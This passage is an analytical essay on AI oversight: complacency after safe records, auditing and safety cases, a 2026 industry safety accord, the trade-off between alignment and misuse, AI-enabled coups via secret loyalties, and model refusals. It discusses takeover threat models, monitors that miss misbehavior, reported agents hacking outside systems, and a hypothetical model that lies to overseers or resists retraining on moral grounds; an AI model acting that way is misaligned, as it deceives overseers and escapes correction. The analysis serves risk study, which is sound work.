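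Even without the temperature data, 24 safe flights justified much less confidence than NASA's managers had. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was still 79%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

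The second was Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam insulation struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The agency repeated its mistake 17 years after a thorough public inquiry, which suggests that the pattern is hard to prevent. These cases are weaker evidence of how common the pattern is, because Vaughan and the later investigators started from disasters. Hardly anybody studies the many small deviations that organizations tolerate without anyone getting hurt.

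A record with few problems can also make people worse at noticing problems, even if their beliefs don't change. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task resembling baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who review alerts about AI agents have a similar job, and better alignment would make real problems rarer. But the volunteers still missed far fewer tools in total when tools were rare, 0.3 per 100 pictures instead of 3.5. Their higher miss rate offset only about 7% of the reduction expected from having fewer tools to find.

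### Calm markets and dry floodplains

Financial history offers many more cases than spaceflight. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) examined whether calm stock markets precede banking crises. Their data cover 60 countries and 259 crises, going back to 1800 for the United States and Britain. For each year, they measured volatility, or how much inflation-adjusted monthly stock returns varied over 12 months. They compared it with a slow-moving trend calculated only from data available at the time.

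Unusually low volatility predicted crises, though the level of volatility did not. When volatility had averaged one percentage point below its trend over the previous five years, the chance of a crisis starting was about one percentage point higher. This is a large effect, since a typical rich country has a 2.7% chance of a banking crisis each year, or one crisis every 37 years. The estimate adjusts for national income, inflation, government debt and political institutions. The effect was smaller for calm periods of one year (0.64 points) or ten years (0.84 points). Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their expectations, and that calm eventually becomes normal and stops encouraging extra risk-taking.

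After calm periods, lending also grew in 37 countries with data from the 1960s on, and financial firms financed more of their assets with debt in 31 countries with data from the 1980s on. Complacency could explain this, but so could banks' risk limits. Many banks calculate these limits from recent volatility, so they can take larger positions in a calm market even if nobody at the bank feels safer. An AI company that automatically relaxed its safeguards after a period without incidents would likewise take more risk even if nobody there had become complacent.

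Countries that had been through a crisis in the previous five years were less likely to have another, perhaps because people had become more careful. Countries with better political institutions also had fewer crises, other things being equal. Although calm periods were dangerous on average, strong institutions still helped, which counts against the idea that such institutions undermine themselves.

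Levees have a similar effect on building. They keep out ordinary floods, so people build behind them, and an extreme flood then destroys more than it would have without the levee. Burby (2006) reports that 79% of the benefits the US Army Corps of Engineers counted when justifying the 1965 New Orleans levee project came from new development that the levees would make possible. Hurricane Katrina flooded much of the city in 2005. Even a recent disaster did not keep builders away around St. Louis, where Pinter (2005) counted 28,000 new homes on land that the Mississippi had flooded in 1993.

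Neither figure shows how much people would have built without the levees. Mård, Di Baldassarre and Mazzoleni (2018) compared 16 countries, using satellite images of lights at night to track how close people lived to rivers. After damaging floods, people in countries with little flood protection tended to move farther from the river, while in well-protected countries the distance did not change significantly. But the sample is small, and the well-protected countries are also richer.

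Building behind a levee may be sensible. If the levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 1%, expected losses fall as long as the value of the property at risk grows less than tenfold. Complacency is a more likely explanation where an official label hides the remaining risk. Once the US government accredits a levee as able to withstand a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the owners of houses behind it no longer have to buy flood insurance to get a federally backed mortgage. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of a flood at least that large is 26%.

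### When each safeguard relies on the others

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States quickly added guards at its nuclear facilities. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this tempting solution could make the facilities less secure. He observed that leaders have to show they are acting after a disaster, even when its causes are unclear and nobody knows the right action.

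Sagan's first concern is common failures, in which one fault defeats every safeguard at once. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* recounts Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps a plane flying if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose each engine stops on one flight in 1,000 and causes a fatal fire on one in a million. A second engine then cuts the chance of a crash from about 1,000 in a million to 3 in a million, but a third and a fourth raise it to 4 in a million. An added guard could likewise work for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

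Sagan also describes shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are watching, and overcompensation, a form of risk compensation in which people take more risks because they trust the extra guards. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft that year. He notes that reviews by more than 100 people had failed to catch switches that were apparently upside down. But he is guessing at the reason, and the reviewers may have lacked a test that would have revealed the mistake.

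How much shirking matters depends on how strong it is. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's illustration, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn finds it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops an attack.

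| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points per extra guard | Bunn: times 0.85 | Bunn: times 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, four guards are barely better than one, while under Bunn's, extra guards either help or do little harm. Bunn adds that more guards can make each one more effective. Guards may run away if they expect attackers to overwhelm them, and a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone. He says no public data show which assumption is right, and proposes testing this with mock attacks.

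Ghaffarzadegan simulated a facility that keeps hiring guards until people feel secure, without improving its ability to supervise them. Security rose at first but then fell because more attackers were hired as guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a decline, but it left the facility more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that adding safeguards is safest when the ability to check them grows too.

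### When approval replaces judgment

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. In the preceding years, its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people involved assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. The plane's good record, reliance on somebody else's check and the existence of a formal document all contributed to the failure.

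An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that passing an audit can be weak evidence of compliance. Industrial plants had to commission pollution audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 plants for two years. For about half of them, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. The ordinary auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut pollution. The ordinary auditors were protecting their income, not being complacent, but anyone who trusted their reports would have become complacent.

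### Organizations that keep looking for failure

Some organizations seem to stay alert for decades. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied what they called *high-reliability organizations*, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Carriers launch and land planes on a small, crowded deck with a young crew that changes constantly. The researchers found that this turnover kept everybody training, and that newcomers' questions made experienced sailors reconsider their routines.

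Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described such organizations as preoccupied with failure. In one of their examples, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The commanders diverted planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they praised the sailor at a ceremony. The rate of serious accidents in US naval aviation fell from more than 50 per 100,000 flight hours around 1950 to about 2 in the 1990s, though better planes and carriers explain part of the improvement.

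If competent institutions are generally like this, vigilance is part of their competence, and success in one area need not weaken oversight. The main objection is that the Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether less reliable organizations also drill and report mistakes. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that air traffic control and aircraft carrier operations are also simpler than the systems that worry accident theorists and leave more room for error, because controllers can keep planes far apart and carriers can suspend flights. Carriers also get feedback many times a day, whereas an AI company might have no experience of the failure it most needs to prevent.

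Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). They had money, discipline, many backups and no accidental nuclear explosions, but he found a long list of near accidents. During the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to confirm whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these planes, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar station and set off a bomb, the base and the bomber would both have gone silent, as they would have after a Soviet attack, so the backup for the warning system had created a new way to trigger a false alarm. Sagan concluded that luck had contributed to the good record, and that officials often played down close calls to protect their organizations.

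### The accord of September 2026

The AI industry has recently had alarming failures, not quiet years, and so far complacency is mostly a worry about how the safeguards it is now building will age. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, mentioned earlier, is the broadest set of these. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump signed it on September 29 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

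1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
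4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows that laws might eventually codify these measures, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Gan points out that it has no penalties. It also sets no limit on speed.

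*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the safeguards, and that these did not prevent the Hugging Face incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI lacked managers who acted on warnings. A board committee that hears directly from the internal team and the auditors could help.

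The four layers do different jobs, so Sagan's calculation about identical guards does not apply directly. But the outer layers depend on the inner ones. If a company's monitoring does not record a kind of misbehavior, its checking team, auditor and board may all report that the controls are working. Each company will presumably also choose and pay its own auditor, since the accord involves no regulator, and the Gujarat experiment shows that audits arranged this way can be very unreliable. Paying auditors from a common fund and rechecking their work at random would be cheap to add.

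The accord could also weaken demand for the tougher rules it leaves open if officials come to regard the matter as settled. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. One gap is information on the speed of AI development. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular, independently audited disclosures of how companies divide their compute, which would let competitors and the public see whether a company that says it is pacing really is.

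### The dispute over safety cases

Some people in the industry want safety cases to control the speed of development. Under this plan, as Westover (2026) describes it in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a company would have to argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns.

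Westover's central objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make unprincipled judgments about complicated and controversial documents, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval." He also warns that a company trying to pass might avoid tests where its models could misbehave, leaving everyone less aware of what the models can do.

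Westover also objects that even auditors who assessed each deployment perfectly might act too late, because a company can be dangerous without deploying anything, for instance if spies steal its models. He accepts that risk assessment is important, but thinks recent incidents are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. In the meantime, he prefers simple limits, such as a ban on using any model for AI research in its first six months, which officials could enforce without judging whether the model is safe.

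The best defense of safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the company. If nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, honest auditors should reject every case, and the plan would slow development even more than Westover's six-month limit. So the dispute is mostly about whether auditors would reject cases in practice. They would be more likely to if their pay didn't depend on the company and if the cases were published. A written argument gives critics something specific to attack, as the Nimrod documents did, though nobody looked at those closely until after the crash. Without a safety case, a company would still judge whether its model was safe, but its reasons would be harder to examine.

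Even imperfect auditors could do some good. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed models are dangerous, and auditors reject half of those and none of the safe ones. The number of dangerous models released falls from 20 to 10. If approval led companies to deploy every model twice as widely, total exposure to dangerous models would return to its original level. Gan describes a worked example by the AI Futures Project in which a safety-case regime cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. That regime includes a government cap on risk as well as outside assessors, and the figures are the group's judgments. Westover's essay appeared on the same group's blog, so people with similar fears about AI disagree about this.

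Safety cases and simple limits can also work together. A fixed delay would give auditors time to examine a case, and would still provide some protection if they approved a bad one.

### Telling complacency from justified confidence

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its strongest models continually test the containment around its frontier training. Frequent attempts to break a safeguard produce evidence about how well it works, even in a year without accidents. But models from one company may share blind spots, and a misaligned model might not report the holes it finds. Using outside testers and other companies' models would reduce these risks.

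Hidden tests are probably the best way to tell whether overseers are still alert. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The lack of successful bombings in the preceding years was weak evidence of how well the screeners were searching. AI companies could similarly insert fake misbehavior into the records that their monitoring staff review, and have auditors count how much of it the staff catch. The tests should be unannounced. Bunn notes that guards at nuclear plants know when a mock attack is coming, which makes lapses such as shirking hard to detect.

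Near-miss reports are harder to interpret, because their number can fall when systems become safer or when people stop reporting. If minor reports disappear while serious incidents continue at the same rate, people have probably stopped reporting. The response to reports also matters. Before a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, American airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. Investigators then found that planes and helicopters near the airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times since October 2021. The records existed, but nobody had moved the helicopter route. An AI company should therefore publish how long it takes to fix the problems its staff report, as well as how many reports it receives.

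If auditors never fail a company, the company may be excellent or the auditors may not be looking hard. Secretly inserting failures and checking how many the auditors catch could show which. Cuts to safety staff can also be a sign of complacency. The Challenger commission criticized NASA for cutting its safety staff while the shuttle program was growing. Cutting AI monitoring staff after years without a serious incident would be reasonable if the remaining staff, perhaps with better software, still caught the same share of inserted failures. If nobody had run this test before the cut, the company would be relying on its past safety record.

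Public opinion could be tracked in the same way. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a poll, taken shortly before the accord, in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. If that share falls after the companies publish good audit results, people may be responding to evidence, but if it falls before any auditor has reported, the signing itself has probably reassured them.

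## Whether AI that obeys its operators makes human misuse more likely

Reliable obedience makes an AI system less likely to escape human control, but also more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon or overthrow a government. Overseers could catch every system that disobeys its operator and still miss the danger of one that obeys the wrong person. So a working alignment method could make responsible use, the last of the five conditions, harder to secure.

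### Why both outcomes look dangerous

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out this trade-off most fully. They define AGI as a system superior to humans in virtually every cognitive ability, not just one that matches people at most intellectual work. They assume that such a system could overpower humanity if it tried.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's first premise is that a misaligned AGI might well try to take over, because power and resources help with almost any goal. One objection is that a moderate amount of power is usually enough, and that specialized actions serve a goal better than general power does. They reply that a vastly superior system could take over with little effort while also pursuing its goal more directly, just as people look after their health in less urgent ways even though they need water most urgently. Another objection is that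 an AGI might be a bundle of habits triggered by circumstances, with no overall goal to maximize. They answer that a general system would almost certainly be able to plan, and that training favors habits that work, which may include seeking power. They consider this argument credible but not established.

The second premise uses the same assumption about power. If an AGI could overpower humanity for its own ends, people could use it to do so for theirs, provided they could control it. An operator cannot carry out a 50-step plot with a system that stops following the plan after the third step, so alignment removes an obstacle to misuse.

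The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that alignment makes misuse more likely by definition, since a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that developers could align a system with a group that includes everyone with a moral claim. Developers could also align it only partly, so that it does not try to seize power but is too unreliable to carry out an elaborate plot. A system that matched only its operators' present goals might be harder to redirect toward a crime, but it would become misaligned if those operators changed their goals. Goals with a natural end, such as having fun tonight, also give a system less reason to seek power than open-ended goals such as maximizing pleasure.

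These possibilities show that the trade-off is not logically necessary, but some of them are hard to rely on. Whoever trains the system chooses which group it serves and can usually retrain it to serve a smaller one.

### What current alignment techniques do

Whether the trade-off exists in practice depends on the techniques used to make AI obey. Training with human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes its answers to questions about pathogens more useful to a terrorist. Companies use the same training to teach models to refuse such questions. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and that a small amount of further training can cheaply remove the refusals altogether.

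In *constitutional AI*, a model rates answers in place of human raters. Its developers acknowledged that this also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems." *Representation engineering* changes a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest, and the reverse change makes it less honest. *Corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it, lets whoever controls the system give it new goals, including terrible ones.

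These techniques require different levels of access. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it, but retraining requires a service that allows it, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internals. Developers have all of this access, and so does anyone who steals or downloads the weights. The argument is stronger for developers than for ordinary customers, whom a company can restrict with filters outside the model. Anthropic's filters against weapons requests, for example, don't make the underlying model any easier to redirect.

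The evidence on misuse by customers has also changed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They also cite later tests by Anthropic and OpenAI that suggest models were becoming more useful for such planning. Most people still lack the laboratory skills and equipment to turn a plan into a weapon, but an AGI could supply much of the missing skill.

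Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think research on robustness, which keeps a system's behavior stable under unusual or hostile inputs, may largely avoid the trade-off. It gives a would-be criminal no new way to steer the system. But a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to fix. They are more optimistic about governance. Less intense AI races, outside risk assessments, clear liability and checks on who rents computing power could each reduce the risk of takeover or misuse without increasing the other.

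### From more controllable to more dangerous

None of this shows that alignment makes the world more dangerous overall, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say alignment techniques may be worth using even if they inevitably increase misuse. The overall effect depends on how much each risk changes. The next table uses invented figures to show how the total risk could change.

| How the system behaves | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of catastrophic misuse | Total |
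|---|---|---|---|
| Too unreliable to carry out a plot | 40% | 1% | 41% |
| Usually obeys, but still has dangerous goals of its own | 35% | 12% | 47% |
| Obeys reliably | 2% | 15% | 17% |

Between the first row and the last, takeover risk falls by 38 points and misuse risk rises by 14, which offsets about 37% of the gain. But progress that stopped at the middle row would make things worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a method could give operators enough control to cause a catastrophe but not enough to prevent a takeover.

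Reliable obedience would increase the total in this example only if the last row's misuse risk exceeded 39%. That could happen if one ruthless person controlled the system, or if anyone could download it and defenders had nothing comparable. The threshold would be lower for someone who considers a lasting dictatorship worse than extinction, and higher for someone who considers it less bad.

The first row may also be the wrong starting point. Companies have little reason to release a system too unreliable to use, so without alignment they might keep it in the laboratory, where it would be less dangerous. Alignment would then cause both the release and the obedience. Trammell similarly suspects that human feedback encouraged companies to release more capable models. This objection is weaker for the systems that worry people most, because they can do harm before release, as the agents that attacked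 Hugging Face did.

### Coups with fewer helpers

People who seize power usually need thousands of others to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to have a KGB commando unit storm the Russian parliament, but the unit would not go ahead, and the coup collapsed within three days.

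Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they serve everyone normally until the coup. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems that excel at weapons design, strategy or hacking, and use them before anyone else catches up.

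Companies usually guard against misuse by customers, with filters and account bans, but in all three cases the plotter may be the person who controls the filters. A system with a secret loyalty would also be a technical success in a sense, because it would be well aligned with the plotter and would appear well aligned to everyone else.

The risks of coups and AI takeovers can rise together as well as trade off. If AI systems seized a country for someone and then handed over power, this would be evidence that alignment had worked. But one participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would also make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. A plotter has to trust the systems to seize power and can't easily use humans to supervise them. The plotter also only needs to *believe* that the systems are loyal, so an alignment method that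 looks convincing but does not work could lead to a coup attempt that ends in an AI takeover. Measures that prevent coups would therefore reduce both risks.

### One project or several

People who fear an AI race sometimes propose merging the West's leading AI companies into a single project. This would reduce the pressure to rush, but one organization would then control the most powerful systems. Forethought, which also published the report on coups, examines this choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

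A single project would have no Western rival to beat. It could combine the West's computing power, build a longer lead over China and use part of that lead to work on safety. It would have fewer systems to secure, and the US government would probably protect it well, so its models would be harder for criminals to steal. More projects also mean more chances of a fatal mistake. If each of three independent projects has a 10% chance of building a system that escapes control, the chance that at least one does is about 27%.

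Forethought doubts the gain would be that large. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal models or even blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to accept a pause. Several companies can also compete to look responsible, by publishing safety research or exposing one another's failures, and government rules might curb the worst rushing.

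A merger would concentrate power more. It would remove the rivals who have both the expertise to detect wrongdoing and a motive to expose it, and it would make a secret loyalty easier to hide. The merged project would lose the commercial pressure to sell its best systems to everybody else. It would also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centers of power. Forethought considers checks and balances on the project possible, but asks what would stop it from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

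Its best guess is that merging is probably harmful, though the overall effect is described as very unclear. *AI centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, but it also concedes that agreeing on high safety standards may be harder with separate projects.

Whether to accept a higher risk of dictatorship to reduce the risk of AI takeover depends largely on how likely takeover is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so even a merger that eliminated this risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than 10 percentage points. Soares, who puts the chance of ruin above 90%, could accept a large risk of dictatorship for a modest reduction in takeover risk. Forethought lists this among the ways it could be wrong.

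Forethought notes that a good single project and good regulation of several projects both depend on the US government doing its job well. A government too weak to restrain competing companies would probably also fail to restrain a merged project that replaced them. If regulation has failed, that is therefore also a reason to expect less from a merger. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them. It suggests one design in which a central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them.

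### Whether the people who solve alignment would use it well

Soares leaves misuse out of his model of ruin because he expects it to be a smaller problem if a group clears all the technical and organizational hurdles on his list. In line with the common-cause view, he is fairly optimistic that the people in such a group would be reasonable, and he considers the remaining risks more moderate and easier to handle.

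Soares's inference is sound if clearing the hurdles takes good judgment. A group that notices warning signs, rejects fake solutions under pressure and gives up speed for safety has shown some of the restraint that responsible use requires. But other items on his list, such as secrecy and probably a long lead over rivals, would help a conspiracy just as much. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat secrecy and exclusive access as risk factors for a coup. A group that clears the hurdles could therefore be unusually careful and also well placed to seize power.

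His inference weakens further if alignment is easy, or if AI systems do most of the research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leading developers are careful. Careful developers solve alignment 80% of the time and, when they do, use the result responsibly 95% of the time. Careless developers solve it 5% of the time by luck, or 50% of the time with automated research, and in either case use the result responsibly 60% of the time.

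| How careless developers solve alignment | Alignment solved | Responsible use, if solved | Solved and used responsibly | Solved and misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By luck (5%) | 13% | 82% | 10% | 2% |
| With automated research (50%) | 53% | 65% | 35% | 18% |

The chance of responsible use is about 64% before we learn whether alignment has been solved. In the first row, learning that it has been solved raises the chance to 82%, because a solution is good evidence that developers are careful. In the second row, it raises the chance by only about two points, because careless developers often find a solution too.

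Automated research still makes the best outcome more than three times as likely in this example. It also makes misuse of an aligned system about eight times as likely, because careless developers now have aligned systems to misuse. Soares's reason for setting misuse aside therefore does not apply if machines solve alignment for people who could not have solved it themselves. The people who solve alignment may also not stay in charge, since a government could take over the project or spies could steal the result.

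### Systems that refuse illegitimate orders

Developers could try to avoid the trade-off by building systems that obey ordinary instructions but refuse catastrophic ones. Anthropic has gone furthest in asking its models to judge for themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have. It directly shapes their training and takes precedence over the company's other guidance.

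*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage from Anthropic's constitution for Claude that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Claude may decline to take part, but it must not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist when they legitimately shut it down or retrain it. Anthropic ranks this last requirement above Claude's other ethical judgments because it cannot yet be sure that training has given Claude good values.

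OpenAI relies less on a model's own view of what is right. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it writes that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." Models should follow a chain of command that covers OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users. OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, on October 29. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets firm boundaries, within which developers and then users direct the model. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) adds that a new principle requires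 models to cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

The two companies' positions are closer than this contrast suggests, since both want models to refuse some orders and accept shutdown. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already ruled out any use of its models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

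Illegitimate orders are often hard to recognize. The Soviet plotters of 1991 claimed that the vice president had lawfully replaced a sick president, and an AI system that had read only their orders might have believed them. Plotters could divide their plan into tasks that look harmless separately. A cautious system would also make the opposite mistake, and might refuse to help a lawful government put down a coup. If refusals cut a reliable system's misuse risk from the 15% in this section's first table to 6%, they would lower the total risk only if they raised takeover risk by less than nine percentage points.

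Refusals could raise takeover risk by making misalignment harder to recognize. A reader commenting on *Claude's new constitution* imagines that staff catch Claude doing something suspicious, and Claude says it lied to prevent a greater catastrophe. Some employees would believe it, so the company might never agree that its training had failed. Anthropic's ban on deceiving overseers should help, because a lie would break the rules whatever the excuse. But a system allowed to refuse on moral grounds could still give a plausible moral reason for refusing work it merely disliked. A short, fixed list of forbidden acts would leave less room for such excuses than general moral judgment, but it would fail to cover more new kinds of plot.

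Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Claude gets a professional's discretion without the accountability. A doctor who makes a terrible decision can lose a license or face a lawsuit, but Claude faces no equivalent penalty. This lack of accountability is a good reason to limit what a system may do on its own initiative. It is a weaker reason to object to refusals, because a person can still do the task or abandon it, though a refusal in an emergency could also lead to deaths.

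The larger weakness is that a refusal stops only people who cannot retrain the system. An essay in Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person obscures the fact that power lies with the company that builds and configures it. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse illegitimate orders from Anthropic itself but to accept legitimate retraining. A leader planning a coup could pass off illegitimate retraining as routine or train a new model that never refuses. But if systems resisted retraining whenever they suspected a plot, a misaligned one could use the same suspicion as an excuse to keep its own goals.

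Human controls on training could close this gap without giving the system a right to resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies adopt rules against using AI for coups, check their models for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several independent parties. A company could also require people from different departments to approve any change to what its models refuse, and keep a record that its leaders cannot delete. Amodei has promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. They could inspect that record, if the chief executive could not dismiss them for reporting what they found.

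## How shared competence and trade-offs combine in one estimate

Shared competence can make two conditions more likely even while one of them weakens the other, so the common-cause view and the trade-off view can both be right about the same pair. To estimate a single correlation, a forecaster has to subtract the effect of the trade-off from the effect of shared competence.

### Two effects on one pair of conditions

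Let C measure shared competence, A how well developers can align their systems, and B how well the world restrains competition. Each is a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Alignment depends on competence with weight *a*, plus luck. Restraint depends on both of the others:

B = bC − dA + noise

The weight *b* is the direct help that competence gives to restraint. The weight *d* is the strength of the trade-off, or how far restraint falls when alignment improves by one unit and competence stays the same. The covariance of A with the first term is ab, and its covariance with the second is −d, so

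Cov(A, B) = ab − d

Because both scores have a standard deviation of 1, this is also their correlation.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.7. Competence alone would give a correlation of +0.49. A trade-off of 0.3 lowers it to +0.19, and a trade-off of 0.6 lowers it to −0.11. The table's probabilities come from these correlations, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve and that a condition holds when its score is above average, which gives each condition a 50% chance. These weights are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI.

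| Trade-off (d) | Correlation of A and B | Chance both hold | Chance of B if A is one unit above average | Chance of B if luck adds one unit to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.49 | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| 0.3 | +0.19 | 28% | 58% | 38% |
| 0.6 | −0.11 | 23% | 46% | 27% |

Even in the last row, an extra unit of competence raises restraint by 0.7 directly and lowers it by 0.42 through better alignment, for a net gain of 0.28. Competence would reduce restraint overall in this example only if *d* exceeded 1. More competent societies would therefore do better on both conditions, even though the conditions are negatively correlated. So an optimist can show that capable countries do well at most things without showing that any two conditions are positively correlated.

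### Success without competence

A forecaster who learns only that alignment has gone unusually well should suspect that the people involved are competent. With a trade-off of 0.3, the forecaster should then raise the chance of restraint from 50% to 58%. If the forecaster also knows that the success was a lucky discovery, the chance should instead fall to 38%, because the discovery weakens restraint as much as any other success would but is not evidence that the institutions are competent.

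Luck here means anything that improves alignment without reflecting competence. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or AI systems might solve it for careless developers, as in the earlier example of automated research. A company might also copy a method that a more careful rival published, without having the judgment that produced it.

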